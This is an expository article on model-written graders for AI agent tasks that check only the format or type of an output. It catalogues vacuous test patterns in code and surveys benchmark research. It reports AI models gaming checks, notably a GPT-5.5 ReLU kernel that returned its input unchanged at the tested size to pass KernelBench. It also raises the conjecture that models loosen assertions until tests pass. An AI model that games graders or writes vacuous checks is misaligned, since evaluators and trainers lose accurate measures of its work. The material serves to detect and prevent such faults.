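# Vacuous success checks: model-written graders that test only the format or type of an output

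## What a grader does and when a success check is vacuous

A vacuous success check is code that reports an AI agent's work as successful whether or not the work is right. An agent is a language model that does a job by running commands, editing files or operating programs. A grader, which many papers call a verifier, is code that takes what the agent produced and returns pass, fail or a score. Developers rely on graders because agents now do more work than anyone could read through, and because comparing models and training them both require judging every attempt.

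Language models increasingly write graders. Some of these graders check only that a file exists, that it parses, or that a field holds a number. An agent can satisfy them with zeros and empty strings, and some of them pass an agent that did nothing. Human programmers have long written tests like this, but a model can write thousands of them, and other models then learn from the pass/fail results.

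### From instruction to score

Harbor is a format for agent tasks. Its guide, *Overview*, describes a task as a folder containing a plain-text instruction, a definition of the environment (usually a container, which runs software in isolation with its own files), a worked solution and a test script. The agent reads the instruction and works in the environment until it stops or runs out of time, and then the test script runs. The script must write a number to a particular file, and that number is the grade. The task's author decides how the script determines the number, so a one-line script that writes 1 would satisfy the format.

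What a grader examines matters as much as the criteria it applies. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, the full record of an attempt, from the outcome, the state of the environment at the end. For example, an agent may say that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. The submission is whatever the grader receives, which may be a line of text, a file or the whole final state of the environment.

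*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines outcome validity as the condition that a positive result indicates success, which a vacuous check fails to meet. The paper separates this from task validity, the condition that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability under test. Tasks that fail this second condition can also produce false successes. An agent that returned empty responses scored 38% on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, because some of the requests are impossible and doing nothing counts as a correct refusal.

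A benchmark averages a model's grades across its tasks and reports the result as the model's score. Reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model makes many attempts and shifts towards the ones that scored well, uses the same kind of number as its reward. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* explains that, for Harbor tasks, its language-model training library runs the grader once after each attempt and uses the resulting number as the reward. The same test script can therefore be used for both benchmarking and training, and a fault in it affects both. *T1* (2026), a paper on training agents for long command-line tasks, states, "No reinforcement signal can be richer than what its verifier can measure."

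### Models that write the whole task

Writing such tasks by hand is slow, so projects that need thousands of them have used language models to write them. *TerminalWorld* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) starts with 80,870 public recordings of people working at a command line. A model reads the text of a recording, infers what the person was trying to do, and writes an instruction that specifies the output file's path and format. It also removes the typos and retries, and the resulting script becomes the reference solution, meaning a solution known to be correct. An agent then builds a container and repairs it until the script runs without error. The same agent compares the files before and after the script runs and writes tests to match the differences. After filtering and trial runs, 1,530 tasks remain. In *Envs-FORGE* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a model rewrites an existing task's instruction,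 data, reference solution, tests and environment together. The new task can enter the training pool only if its own solution scores 1 on its own tests.

No one outside such a pipeline specifies the right answer. If the model misreads the task, the instruction, solution and tests can all contain the same mistake, and if it writes tests that check very little, its own solution will pass them. Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Tmax*, had one model write the instructions, files, containers and tests for what became a set of 13,565 training tasks. Before repairs, a second model judged that 76.4% of the tasks had graders too weak to enforce the correct solution. That category includes more than vacuous checks, but the figure suggests that first-draft graders are usually weak.

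### Five submissions to one small task

Suppose an agent finds a file called `orders.csv` in its environment:

```
customer,amount,status
Ana,120,paid
Ben,80,paid
Ana,50,refunded
```

Its instruction is to write `summary.json` with two fields: `total_revenue`, which excludes refunded orders, and `top_customer`, the customer who spent the most. The correct values are 200 and "Ana". Here are two Python graders for the task.

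```python
import json

def format_only(path):
    try:
        s = json.load(open(path))
        return (isinstance(s["total_revenue"], (int, float))
                and isinstance(s["top_customer"], str))
    except (OSError, ValueError, KeyError, TypeError):
        return False

def content(path):
    try:
        s = json.load(open(path))
        return s["total_revenue"] == 200 and s["top_customer"] == "Ana"
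    except (OSError, ValueError, KeyError, TypeError):
        return False
```

Both graders fail a submission if the file is missing, is not valid JSON (a common text format for structured data) or lacks a field. `format_only` then checks whether the revenue is a number and the customer is text, while `content` checks whether both values are correct. Five submissions show the difference.

| What the agent leaves behind | Kind of submission | `format_only` | `content` |
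|---|---|---|---|
| no `summary.json` | null submission | fail | fail |
| `{}` | empty object | fail | fail |
| `{"total_revenue": 0, "top_customer": ""}` | placeholder submission | pass | fail |
| `{"total_revenue": 250, "top_customer": "Ana"}` | near miss | pass | fail |
| `{"total_revenue": 200, "top_customer": "Ana"}` | correct file | pass | pass |

A null submission is an empty answer or an environment still in its starting state. A placeholder submission has the right fields but meaningless content. The near miss is a complete, sensible-looking answer with one important error. Here, the agent added up all three rows but forgot the refund. An agent that is actually trying is more likely to produce the near miss than any of the other three wrong submissions.

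### The test oracle

Whoever wrote `content` had to know that the answer was 200 and "Ana". Software testers call the source of such knowledge a test oracle. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define it as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour in the system under test, and they trace the term to work by William Howden in 1978. A formal specification, an earlier version of the program, or a person who knows what the program is for can serve as an oracle. The survey also covers implicit oracles, which detect only "obvious" faults such as a crash. A format-only check is close to an implicit oracle. `format_only` contains nothing about the task except the names and types of two fields, and its author could have written it without opening `orders.csv`.

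An oracle can also be wrong. Suppose the model that wrote the task left the refund out of its reference solution and copied the result into the grader. The grader would then test for 250, pass the near miss and fail the correct file. This grader does check content, but its answer key is wrong, so it needs a different repair than a vacuous check does.

An oracle is complete if it passes everything correct, and sound if everything it passes is correct. In *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011) point out that an earlier theory of testing required only completeness, so an oracle that returns true for every program would qualify. They add that oracles are rarely sound in practice, since an oracle that observes only part of the output will miss faults in the rest. It is therefore ordinary for a grader to pass wrong work sometimes, but a vacuous grader does so across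 a whole class of outputs.

### A formal definition

Let Y be the set of everything an agent could leave behind on a task, including nothing. Let G(y) be 1 if submission y is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let V(y) be 1 if the grader passes y and 0 if it fails it. G is the ground truth, which Barr and colleagues describe as a conceptual oracle that always gives the right answer and that nobody can know in any but the most trivial cases. A perfect grader would have V(y) = G(y) throughout. A grader is vacuous on a class C of submissions if

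V(y) = 1 for every y in C, although G(y) = 1 for some of them and G(y) = 0 for others.

Within C, the verdict is the same whether or not the work is right. C must be defined by the form of the output, for example "every file that parses and has both fields". Otherwise any grader with a single false pass would count as vacuous, because C could contain just the wrongly passed file and the correct file, which both pass. A grader that fails everything is equally uninformative, but an agent gains nothing from it. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found many such graders among those written by models.

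There are two kinds of vacuous check. The worse kind passes the null submission. In the extreme case V returns 1 on all of Y, but a grader can pass an idle agent and still fail some outputs. For example, code that only confirms that `orders.csv` is unaltered would pass an agent that did nothing and fail one that corrupted the file. The milder kind, the format-only check, requires the agent to produce something, but passes every well-formed output and fails the rest. Graders differ in how much structure they require, and one that required only valid JSON would accept even an empty object.

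The distinction matters because the commonest safeguards catch only the worse grade, or neither. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution that passes all graders, and says this "verifies graders are correctly configured". It does so in one direction only, by ruling out a grader that rejects this particular correct answer. A grader that always returns 1 passes the same test, and so it would also meet the reference-solution condition in *Envs-FORGE*. *UI-Mate* (2026), a paper on training agents that operate graphical interfaces, requires two things of every task. In its notation

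R(E₀) = 0 and R(E\*) = 1,

where R is the grader, E₀ the starting state and E\* the finished reference state. This excludes any grader that passes the null submission. It does not exclude `format_only`, which fails a missing file and passes the correct one, exactly as the condition asks. *UI-Mate* treats the condition as evidence of internal consistency and no more, on the ground that the reference state and the grader can share a blind spot.

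Rejecting the placeholder doesn't make a grader strong either. A grader that required a revenue above zero and a customer whose name appears in `orders.csv` would fail the zeros and empty strings but still pass 250 and "Ana". Most people would call that grader weak rather than vacuous, because its verdict depends partly on content. The boundary between the two is a matter of degree, so the near miss is the most informative of the four wrong submissions.

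### Acceptance rates

A grader's true-acceptance rate is the share of correct submissions that it passes, and its false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong submissions that it passes. On the five submissions above, both graders have a true-acceptance rate of 100%. The false-acceptance rate is 0% for `content` and 50% for `format_only`, which passes two of the four wrong submissions.

The 50% depends on the choice of wrong submissions as much as on the grader. If every wrong answer is a missing file, `format_only` has a false-acceptance rate of 0%. If the agent always writes a file with the right fields, every wrong answer is a placeholder or a near miss, and the rate is 100%. A grader can therefore look adequate when its author tests it on a weak model, then accept every wrong answer from a stronger one. Readers need the list of wrong submissions to interpret any published false-acceptance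 rate.

Yin and colleagues built such a list for 222 tasks, with 1,566 correct submissions and 3,427 wrong ones. The wrong ones include untouched starting states, partial solutions, near misses and attacks on the grader. They score a grader by adding the percentage of correct submissions it passes to the percentage of wrong ones it fails, then subtracting 100. If the grader always returns a verdict, this equals the true-acceptance rate minus the false-acceptance rate. A perfect grader scores 100, and one that gives every submission the same verdict scores 0. By this measure, `format_only` scores 50 on the five submissions and 0 on the three that are well-formed.

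### Where the word comes from

In logic, "if A then B" counts as true whenever A is false, and logicians call such a statement vacuously true. For example, "every refunded order in this file belongs to Ben" is vacuously true if the file has no refunded orders. This came to matter in practice in model checking, where a program tests a mathematical model of a circuit or protocol against a formula about its behaviour over time. If the modelled circuit never issues a request, perhaps because an engineer wired the model wrongly, it satisfies the formula "every request eventually receives an answer", and the tool reports success.

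In the 1990s researchers began to examine such successes. Kupferman and Vardi's *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* notes that when a check succeeded, most tools offered no witness that an engineer could inspect to see why. It also describes a growing awareness that the system or the specification might contain an error even when a check succeeded, and credits Beer and colleagues with a method for detecting vacuous passes. Purandare and Somenzi's *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* calls the paper by Beer and colleagues seminal, and describes the target as properties that hold in a model and could be strengthened without failing. The idea carries over to graders fairly well. The correct `summary.json` passes the test "`total_revenue` is a number", and it would also pass the stronger test "`total_revenue` is 200". Since the task requires the stronger condition, the weaker test left out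 part of the task.

Some graders are vacuous in the strict logical sense. For example, code that checks every row of an output table will pass a table with no rows. `format_only` is vacuous in a looser sense, because what it tests has no bearing on whether the revenue is right.

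## The forms a vacuous check takes in code

Anyone who reads `format_only` can see that it never tests the revenue, but other vacuous checks are harder to spot. Some contain the right answer (200 and "Ana") and still pass an agent that did nothing, because the comparison never runs or because other code discards its failure.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) has the fullest catalogue of these faults in model-written tests. It is a benchmark in which an agent receives a compiled program and its documentation and must write new source code that behaves the same way. Its 200 tasks have 248,853 tests. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about four fifths of them and took the rest from the programs' existing test suites. Some of the agent's draft tests had missing or trivially true assertions, so the researchers built a linter, a program that searches code for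 suspicious patterns, and had the agent revise whatever it flagged. The linter has 21 rules, and most of the forms below correspond to one of them.

The examples are tests for pytest, the Python testing tool that ProgramBench also uses. A pytest test is a function that fails if any error escapes from it, including the error that `assert` raises when its condition is false. Otherwise it passes, so a test that does nothing passes. *Rotten Green Tests in Google Test* (2023) describes this as common in testing tools, which count a test as passed if it has not reported a failure. In the code, `load()` stands for a function that opens and parses `summary.json`, and raises an error if the file is missing or is not valid JSON.

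### Presence and shape

The simplest graders check only surface properties of the output, such as its type or format. Each line below could be a grader's entire check, and the comment beside it gives an example of a trivial output that would pass.

```python
assert os.path.exists("summary.json")                # an empty file
assert os.path.getsize("summary.json") > 0           # a single character
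s = load()                                           # {}
assert "total_revenue" in s and "top_customer" in s  # both fields, any content
assert isinstance(s["total_revenue"], (int, float))  # a zero in the revenue field
```

Of the five submissions to the `orders.csv` task, the first three lines each reject only the one that leaves no file. The last two lines also reject `{}`, but they pass the placeholder, the near miss and the correct file. A grader with all five lines passes exactly the same submissions as a grader with only the last two, though it looks more thorough. No line depends on the number 200, so more lines like these can only restrict the form of the output.

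Suppose the instruction is instead to write a script, `summarise.py`, that reads `orders.csv` and writes `summary.json`. A grader can run the script and check its exit code, the number a program returns when it stops. By convention, 0 means no error occurred.

```python
r = subprocess.run(["python", "summarise.py"])
assert r.returncode == 0
```

A check that only tests whether a script runs without an error will pass an empty `summarise.py`, since Python has nothing to run, and fail a real attempt that crashes on its last line. Yang and colleagues print four weak tests from the agent's real output, one of which runs a program with the option `--help` and checks only that the exit code is 0, so a program that prints no help text would pass.

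### Conditions that cannot be false

A test can also read the file and then not ask anything of it.

```python
def test_revenue():
    s = load()
```

This check fails if the file is missing or malformed, because `load()` raises an error, but it passes any file that loads, even one containing only `{}`. Programmers call a test without assertions a smoke test. *Rotten Green Tests* (Delplanque, Ducasse and colleagues, 2018) describes smoke tests as quick, cursory checks on whether a feature is ready for further testing, and takes no position on whether to use them. When a grade depends only on a smoke test, no further testing follows, and the test becomes a format-only check. If the function's body is just `pass`, the Python statement that does nothing, the null submission passes too.

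A condition can mention the right answer and still have no bearing on the verdict:

```python
def test_revenue():
    s = load()
    assert s["total_revenue"] == 200 or True
```

Anything `or True` is true, so the revenue value doesn't affect the result. Python evaluates the left side first, so `{}` still fails because the missing field raises an error. The placeholder and the near miss both pass. Someone skimming the file would see the number 200 and could easily mistake this for a content check.

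The most plausible-looking member of this family compares the output with a value that the test itself produced. Programmers often keep a "golden" file, a stored copy of the correct output, and compare later outputs with it. A convenient way to create one is to let the test save it on the first run:

```python
def test_matches_golden():
    actual = Path("summary.json").read_text()
    if not Path("golden.json").exists():
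        Path("golden.json").write_text(actual)
    assert actual == Path("golden.json").read_text()
```

In a long-lived project, saving the first output as the golden file is reasonable, because someone inspects that copy and later runs compare against it. A grader usually runs once, in a fresh container that holds no `golden.json`, so it saves the agent's own file and then compares that file with itself. Any readable text file passes, even an empty one. The ProgramBench linter has a rule for tests that write their own golden file, with the note that such a test "always passes". A grader that imports the agent's script to compute the expected revenue would have the same fault.

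A sound test can become vacuous without anyone editing it. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026), a paper on limiting what agents' actions disclose, describes a program that generated a table of settings and a test that compared the table with a handwritten version. The test was correct until the handwritten table was no longer needed and the developers deleted it. The test then compared the generator with itself, and 49 assertions kept passing in the project's automatic checks. The developers replaced this comparison with handwritten expected values, which they had captured from the reviewed code before the switch.

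### Assertions that never run

In the next examples the assertions are correct and would catch the near miss if they ran. The trouble is the code around them.

```python
def test_summary():
    if os.path.exists("summary.json"):
        s = load()
        assert s["total_revenue"] == 200
        assert s["top_customer"] == "Ana"
```

If the agent wrote no file, Python skips the indented lines, reaches the end of the function and reports a pass. An early `return` when the file is missing has the same effect. The grader rejects the other three wrong submissions, so its false-acceptance rate is 25%, half that of `format_only`. But it rewards an agent for doing nothing, which `format_only` does not, and the false-acceptance rate doesn't show this difference.

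Loops fail in a similar way.

```python
def test_fields():
    right = {"total_revenue": 200, "top_customer": "Ana"}
    for field, value in load().items():
        assert value == right[field]
```

The loop goes through the fields in the agent's file and checks each against the right answer. `{}` has no fields, so the loop body never runs and the test passes. The placeholder and the near miss fail. The test therefore passes an agent that leaves out the revenue but fails one that gets it wrong. A small fix is to loop over `right`, which always has two entries, and look up each field in the submission.

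Python's `all()`, which reports whether every item in a list meets a condition, returns true for an empty list, and so `assert all(...)` over the agent's fields has the same hole. A third version collects the errors and then asserts that there are none:

```python
    wrong = [f for f, v in load().items() if v != right[f]]
    assert not wrong
```

Another form of the check collects errors in a list and then asserts that the list is empty. The assertion always runs, but an empty submission produces no errors, so it passes. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on controlling what agents spend and confirming that they finish, reports 14 tests with this defect in its own project. Three of them guarded security properties, and they still passed after the developers replaced the code that registers an agent's tools with code that does nothing. The developers' first scanner for such tests caught assertions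 inside loops but missed the version that collects errors first. They had just finished defining the defect when they wrote it, which suggests that careful reading isn't a dependable defence.

Sometimes the author writes a good validator and forgets to use it.

```python
def check_values(s):
    assert s["total_revenue"] == 200
    assert s["top_customer"] == "Ana"

def test_summary():
    s = load()
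```

By default, pytest runs only functions whose names begin with `test`, so `check_values` runs only if a test calls it. No test does, so even `{}` passes. Two of ProgramBench's rules flag a related problem, in which a test's description mentions a golden file but the code never uses it or never compares it with anything by equality.

#### Rotten green tests

Most of these forms are what Delplanque and colleagues (2018), in research on human-written tests, call rotten green tests, which are passing ("green") tests that contain assertions but do not execute them. Their main example comes from Pharo, a programming language and environment. The test is meant to print a collection's elements into a stream, split the resulting text at the commas and check each piece. Its author misunderstood how streams work, so the text variable stays empty, splitting it yields no pieces, and the loop containing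 the only assertion never runs that assertion. Someone reported the fault in February 2013, but a maintainer closed the report without changing anything because the test was green. The test was still there at the end of 2017.

Delplanque and colleagues consider a rotten test worse than no test. If nobody had tested the printing method, a coverage tool, which records the lines of a program that tests execute, would have shown that its lines were never executed. The rotten test executes those lines without checking the method's output, so the tool counts them as covered. This also matters for generated tests, because ProgramBench's agent wrote new tests until it reached a coverage target, and a test adds to coverage whether or not it asserts anything.

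Finding rotten tests takes two steps. The first is to read the code and set aside tests that contain no assertions, either directly or through helper functions, because these are smoke tests. The second is to run the remaining tests and see whether their assertions execute, which they do in good tests but not in rotten ones. In a larger study, also titled *Rotten Green Tests*, Delplanque, Ducasse and colleagues (2019) applied this method to 19,905 tests in mature Pharo projects and found 294 rotten ones, about 1.5%.

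Martinez, Etien and colleagues (2019), in *RTj*, examined 67 popular Java projects and found 427 rotten tests in 26 of them. More than half, 253, had their assertions inside an `if` branch that was skipped, as in the test above. In one from Apache Flink, a data-processing system, the condition is false on every run. A test from Alibaba's Sentinel project loops over a list that is always empty, and a shared Flink test always returns before its assertions. Aranega, Delplanque and colleagues (2021), in *Rotten green tests in Java, Pharo and Python*, extended the search to about a hundred projects in each of the three languages and found real bugs that rotten tests had hidden in Pharo and Python code. In C++, an enhanced version of the Google Test tool found 183 rotten assertions in the tests of LLVM, a widely used compiler project, and one in Google Test's own tests. All of these tools can raise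 false alarms, mostly over assertions meant to run only under certain conditions, but experienced programmers do write rotten tests and leave them in place for years.

Unlike a programmer's test, which runs against one program, a grader runs against many submissions, so an assertion may execute on one and not on another. When `test_summary` with its `if` runs on the reference solution, both assertions execute, and a search for rotten tests would classify it as good. It is rotten only on the null submission. Delplanque and colleagues (2018) noticed that helper functions can similarly work in one test and be rotten in another. Their method would also miss the uncalled `check_values`, but for a different reason: `test_summary` in that version contains no assertion and no call to a helper, so the method would classify it as a smoke test.

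### Failures turned into passes

An assertion can also run, fail and have no effect.

```python
def test_summary():
    try:
        s = load()
        assert s["total_revenue"] == 200 and s["top_customer"] == "Ana"
    except Exception:
        pass
```

`try` and `except` let a program handle errors instead of stopping. In Python, a failed assertion is an error of the type `Exception`, so the last two lines discard it along with any missing-file error, and all five submissions pass. If the grader caught only narrower types, such as `OSError` for missing files and `KeyError` for missing fields, failed assertions would not be caught, and the placeholder and the near miss would fail. The null submission and `{}` would still pass. The `content` grader also catches errors but returns `False` when it does, so catching errors is not in itself the fault.

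One of the real tests that Yang and colleagues quote has this form. It runs a program on `input.json`, parses the output, asserts that the result has a length above zero and discards any exception. Even without the `except` clause, it would accept any non-empty JSON object.

Graders that run a program can make the same mistake with exit codes:

```python
r = subprocess.run(["python", "summarise.py"])
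assert r.returncode in [0, 1, 2]
```

Python returns 1 when a script crashes with an uncaught error and 2 when it can't find the script. A grader that accepts both codes therefore passes a script that crashes and an agent that wrote no script. ProgramBench's linter flags any list of accepted exit codes because such a list "launders non-zero exits". A test's author chooses the input and so can work out which code is right, even when that code isn't zero. The search tool `grep`, for example, returns 1 when it finds no match.

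The last place to lose a failure is the script that records the grade. In a format such as Harbor's, a careless test script might read:

```bash
python check.py
echo 1 > reward.txt
```

A shell script continues after a failed command unless it is written to stop. If the line after `check.py` records a 1, it will do so even when `check.py` correctly rejects a submission for its content.

### Correct comparisons on uninformative inputs

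A grader can compare the output with the right answer, run every assertion and report every failure, and still establish very little if a trivial program would pass its test case. In the script version of the task, for example, the grader's author wants to check that `summarise.py` excludes refunds, and so tests it on a file that contains only refunds.

```python
def test_refunds():
    Path("orders.csv").write_text("customer,amount,status\nAna,50,refunded\n")
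    subprocess.run(["python", "summarise.py"])
    assert load()["total_revenue"] == 0
```

The expected value, zero, is correct, but a script that ignores `orders.csv` and always writes the placeholder zero also passes. The near-miss script, which adds up every row, including refunds, writes 50 and fails. With a file that contains only paid orders, the placeholder script fails and the near-miss script passes, because there are no refunds to account for. Each file catches only one of the two wrong scripts, so the grader needs both files, or one file that mixes paid and refunded orders.

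The standard example in the literature is ReLU, a function that neural networks use all the time. It leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

relu(x) = max(0, x).

Zhu and colleagues' checklist for benchmark builders requires that test inputs affect the output. They observe that random negative numbers can't properly test ReLU. The correct output is zero for every negative input, so code that always returns zeros passes. If every input is positive, the correct output is always the input itself, so code that returns its input unchanged also passes.

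That second case occurred in KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks in which a model writes fast code for graphics processors (a "kernel") to replace a reference version written in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. KernelBench's grader ran both versions on random inputs between 0 and 1 and compared the results. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had written a kernel for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, that returned the input unchanged whenever it had the size used in the test. Because the test inputs contained no negative numbers, the kernel passed as correct, with a measured speed 374 times that of the reference. The researchers added three sets of inputs, the originals multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, and required a kernel to be right on all four sets. The added tests affected 14% of the 250 tasks, and the negated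 inputs exposed most of the failures. Some failures were numerical faults rather than shortcuts, so the 14% includes more than ReLU-like cases.

When the right output is constant, checking it can't show whether the code did the computation, whatever the inputs. Zhang and colleagues found three KernelBench tasks where the output is always zero. One takes the largest number in each row of a table, subtracts the mean of that single number, which is the number itself, and applies a function that maps zero to zero. GPT-5.5 recognised all three cases and returned zeros directly, 34 to 235 times as fast as the reference. The grader correctly passed these solutions, since zeros are the right answer. But the tasks were invalid as tests because solving them takes no skill at writing fast kernels, and Zhang and colleagues removed them.

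Between these extremes are tasks whose output barely changes from one input to the next. In one, a kernel must compare a table of about a billion random predictions with a list of targets and return the average error. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 wrote a kernel that wrongly matched the targets to the table's rows instead of its columns. An average over so many random pairs comes out almost the same either way, so the result stayed within the permitted error of 0.001 on all four sets of inputs. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, report that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had counted about 40 problematic KernelBench tasks, some of them because the output varied too little between random inputs. The average speedup of Lange and colleagues' own system fell from 3.13 to 1.49 when they excluded the tasks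 they considered contaminated.

Researchers disagree about how varied the inputs should be. Zhu and colleagues criticise KernelBench for changing only the values in its inputs and never their dimensions or memory layout. After re-examining kernels reported by Lange and colleagues, they concluded that KernelBench overstated correctness by about 31 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues keep the dimensions fixed because programmers legitimately tune a kernel to one size, and a test at other sizes would penalise this. They add that varying the size would have missed the ReLU shortcut, which falls back to correct code at every size except the one in the test. Zhang's approach seems right for a task that states a size, and Zhu's for a task that asks for general-purpose code. In either case, the instruction has to specify which inputs count.

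#### Checks that something is absent

A related fault appears when a grader tests only that a particular wrong result is absent:

```python
assert load().get("total_revenue") != 250
```

This check catches the near miss, presumably because the author had the forgotten refund in mind. But the placeholder passes, and so does `{}`, because `.get` finds no revenue and returns an empty value, which is not 250. ProgramBench's linter has a rule for tests in which every assertion is negative.

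*Doc2Harness* (2026), a benchmark in which models build the software that surrounds a coding agent, needs tests that pass when something is absent, because some of its requirements are prohibitions. For example, the agent's file-reading tool must refuse to read files outside the working folder, and the test checks that the forbidden content does not appear. On its own, this test would also pass a tool that can't read any file. The benchmark therefore pairs such tests with positive controls, which are checks that should succeed if the tool works. One control confirms that the tool's results reach the place where the test looks for them, and another makes an ordinary, permitted read. A third uses a permitted input of the same kind as the forbidden one. If the test uses a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) leading out of the folder, the control uses a link that stays inside it,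 which exposes a tool that refuses all links. If a control fails, the benchmark marks the tests that depend on it as failed, whatever their own results.

### What ProgramBench's severity levels mean

Yang and colleagues give each of their 21 rules a severity. Fourteen are HIGH, which marks tests "likely to pass trivially incorrect implementations". Six are MED, for assertions that are weak but not necessarily vacuous. The one LOW rule flags tests whose "CATCHES" documentation note is missing or too short. The four printed examples show that the agent wrote exit-code-only tests, swallowed exceptions, either-or assertions and very short text matches. The rules for the other forms show what the researchers thought worth searching for, but not how often each form turned up.

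The severity levels do not line up with the distinction between vacuous and weak. Two of the HIGH rules mostly catch weak checks, and the two remaining printed examples illustrate them. One test accepts output that starts with `gcc -c` or with `clang -c`, the names of two compilers, when only one of them can be what the original program prints. The other looks for a single asterisk in a program's output and checks that the exit code is 0. Translated to the `orders.csv` task, they would look like this:

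```python
assert load()["total_revenue"] in (200, 250)
assert "Ana" in open("summary.json").read()
```

Both lines fail the placeholder and pass the near miss. Their verdicts depend partly on the content, so they are weak rather than vacuous. Checking for an asterisk is weaker than checking for "Ana", because an asterisk could appear in almost any listing, while "Ana" is the full correct answer to half the task. The linter would still flag "Ana", because the rule covers every text match shorter than 15 characters. Another HIGH rule flags an `if` and `else` that both contain assertions, as a sign that the author didn't know which result to expect. Martinez and colleagues treat that pattern as a special case, because one branch always runs. Their example is a test that correctly expects one result under Java 9 and another under other versions.

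Loops and `all()` calls without a check that the list is non-empty are rated only MED, although `test_fields` above accepts `{}`. This is probably because a linter reads code without running it. It can detect that a list might be empty but not whether it ever is, and a loop over a list that always has two entries is sound. File-existence checks are also rated MED. When the program under test is supposed to create a file in response to a command, the file's appearance is some evidence that the command works, even if the content is wrong. So for these rules MED reflects doubt about whether the test is vacuous, and some of the tests they flag are as bad as those rated HIGH.

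Over-flagging does a benchmark's builders little harm, since the agent only has to revise a test that may have been adequate, but gaps in the rules do more. The linter has a rule for tests that check only exit codes, lengths and whether a text consists of digits, but none of its 21 rules, as the paper describes them, mentions field names or data types. That omission is understandable for ProgramBench, whose tests mostly inspect text that programs print, but the same rules applied to a grader for `summary.json` would miss `format_only`. The researchers also ran every test against a dummy program and discarded any that it passed, and the combined measures cut the dummy's average pass rate from 18.5% to 3.7%. But a dummy that prints no JSON would fail `format_only`, so this filter would also keep the test.

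### The weakest submission that passes each form

The table lists the least an agent can submit and still pass each check. The third column shows whether the check accepts the near miss, or a script that makes the same mistake. Several checks reject the near miss but accept a submission with much less in it, so an author who tests a grader on only one of the two can overlook the fault.

| Form | Weakest submission that passes | Near miss | ProgramBench rule |
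|---|---|---|---|
| File exists | empty file | pass | MED |
| File is not empty | file with one character | pass | MED |
| JSON parses, with no assertion | `{}` | pass | HIGH |
| Field names and types match | placeholder | pass | none |
| Exit code is 0 | empty script | pass | HIGH |
| Test body is only `pass` | nothing | pass | HIGH |
| `assert X or True` | placeholder | pass | HIGH |
| Comparison with a file the test wrote | empty file | pass | HIGH |
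| `if` without `else` | nothing | fail | HIGH |
| Loop or `all()` over the agent's own fields | `{}` | fail | MED |
| Validator that no test calls | `{}` | pass | HIGH |
| `except Exception: pass` | nothing | pass | HIGH |
| List of accepted exit codes | nothing | pass | HIGH |
| Script that always records a 1 | nothing | pass | none |
| Input whose right answer is zero | script that always writes zeros | fail | none |
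| Only a negative assertion | `{}` | fail | MED |

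## Why language models write such checks, and how often

A model has to open `orders.csv` and add up the right rows to write `content`, the grader that tests for 200 and "Ana", but it only has to read the instruction to write `format_only`. This difference in effort probably explains much of why models write format-only checks, though researchers have measured only parts of the explanation. Most of the evidence concerns unit tests, which are small tests of a single function or class. Models have been writing unit tests for longer than they have been writing graders, and the hard part of both is supplying the right answer.

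### Not knowing the right answer

*Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 178 publications, several of which show that models often get expected results wrong. In an evaluation by Yuan and colleagues, 85.5% of failed test runs failed on an assertion. In another, by Koziolek and colleagues, the generated tests executed every statement of a function called CRC_GEN, but none of their assertions was correct. Because of such errors, a system called TestChain has one agent choose the inputs and another calculate the expected outputs by running Python.

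These failures have been measured, but the explanation that models respond to them by asserting less is a plausible conjecture. A model that can't work out whether the revenue should be 200 or 250 can still assert that it is a number, and that check will never fail a correct file.

Not knowing the right output can't be the whole cause, however. The agent that wrote ProgramBench's tests had the original program, its source code and its documentation, and could learn the right output for any input by running the program. It still wrote the test that runs `--help` and checks only the exit code. Copying the help text into an assertion would have taken one more command, so habit or a tendency to save effort seems a likelier explanation there, though nobody has measured either.

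Taking the expected value from existing code brings a different risk, because the code may be wrong. Huang and colleagues, also in the survey, gave models incorrect code to write tests for, and some of the resulting tests accepted the faulty behaviour. A grader with this flaw compares outputs to a wrong answer, whereas a vacuous one checks only their format or type.

### Selection for tests that pass

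Most systems for generating tests run each draft and return any error to the model, which then revises the test. In *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2026) used a simple version of this loop on 393 Java classes. They prompted the model for the tests needed to reach 100% code coverage, gave it up to five rounds of repair, and removed any tests that still failed before scoring the rest. Across the methods they compared, about 20% of the generated tests did not compile and almost 43% failed at least one assertion.

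Such a loop favours vacuous tests, because a vacuous test never fails on correct code. Suppose that a share v of the drafts is vacuous, and that a share q of the other drafts passes on the reference solution. After the failures are gone, vacuous tests make up

v / (v + (1 − v)q)

of what remains. If 10% of the drafts are vacuous and half of the others pass, the vacuous share rises to 18%. This much is arithmetic. The size of the effect in practice depends on what models do with a failing test. If they correct the expected value, q rises and the effect shrinks. If they loosen the assertion until it passes, v rises as well. How often they do the second is conjecture.

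The measured results are consistent with a selection effect but don't prove one. Konstantinou and colleagues also applied mutation testing, which inserts small artificial faults into a program and counts how many the tests detect. With the simple loop, the tests executed 50% of the lines and detected 34% of the faults. A test can't detect a fault in a line it never runs, so if the faults were spread evenly over the lines, the tests missed about a third of the faults in the lines they did run. Some of the missed faults may be changes that no test could detect. The models were also well behind current ones: GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3. Chu and colleagues similarly conclude that, across the field, feedback loops help make tests run but don't by themselves establish that the tests detect faults.

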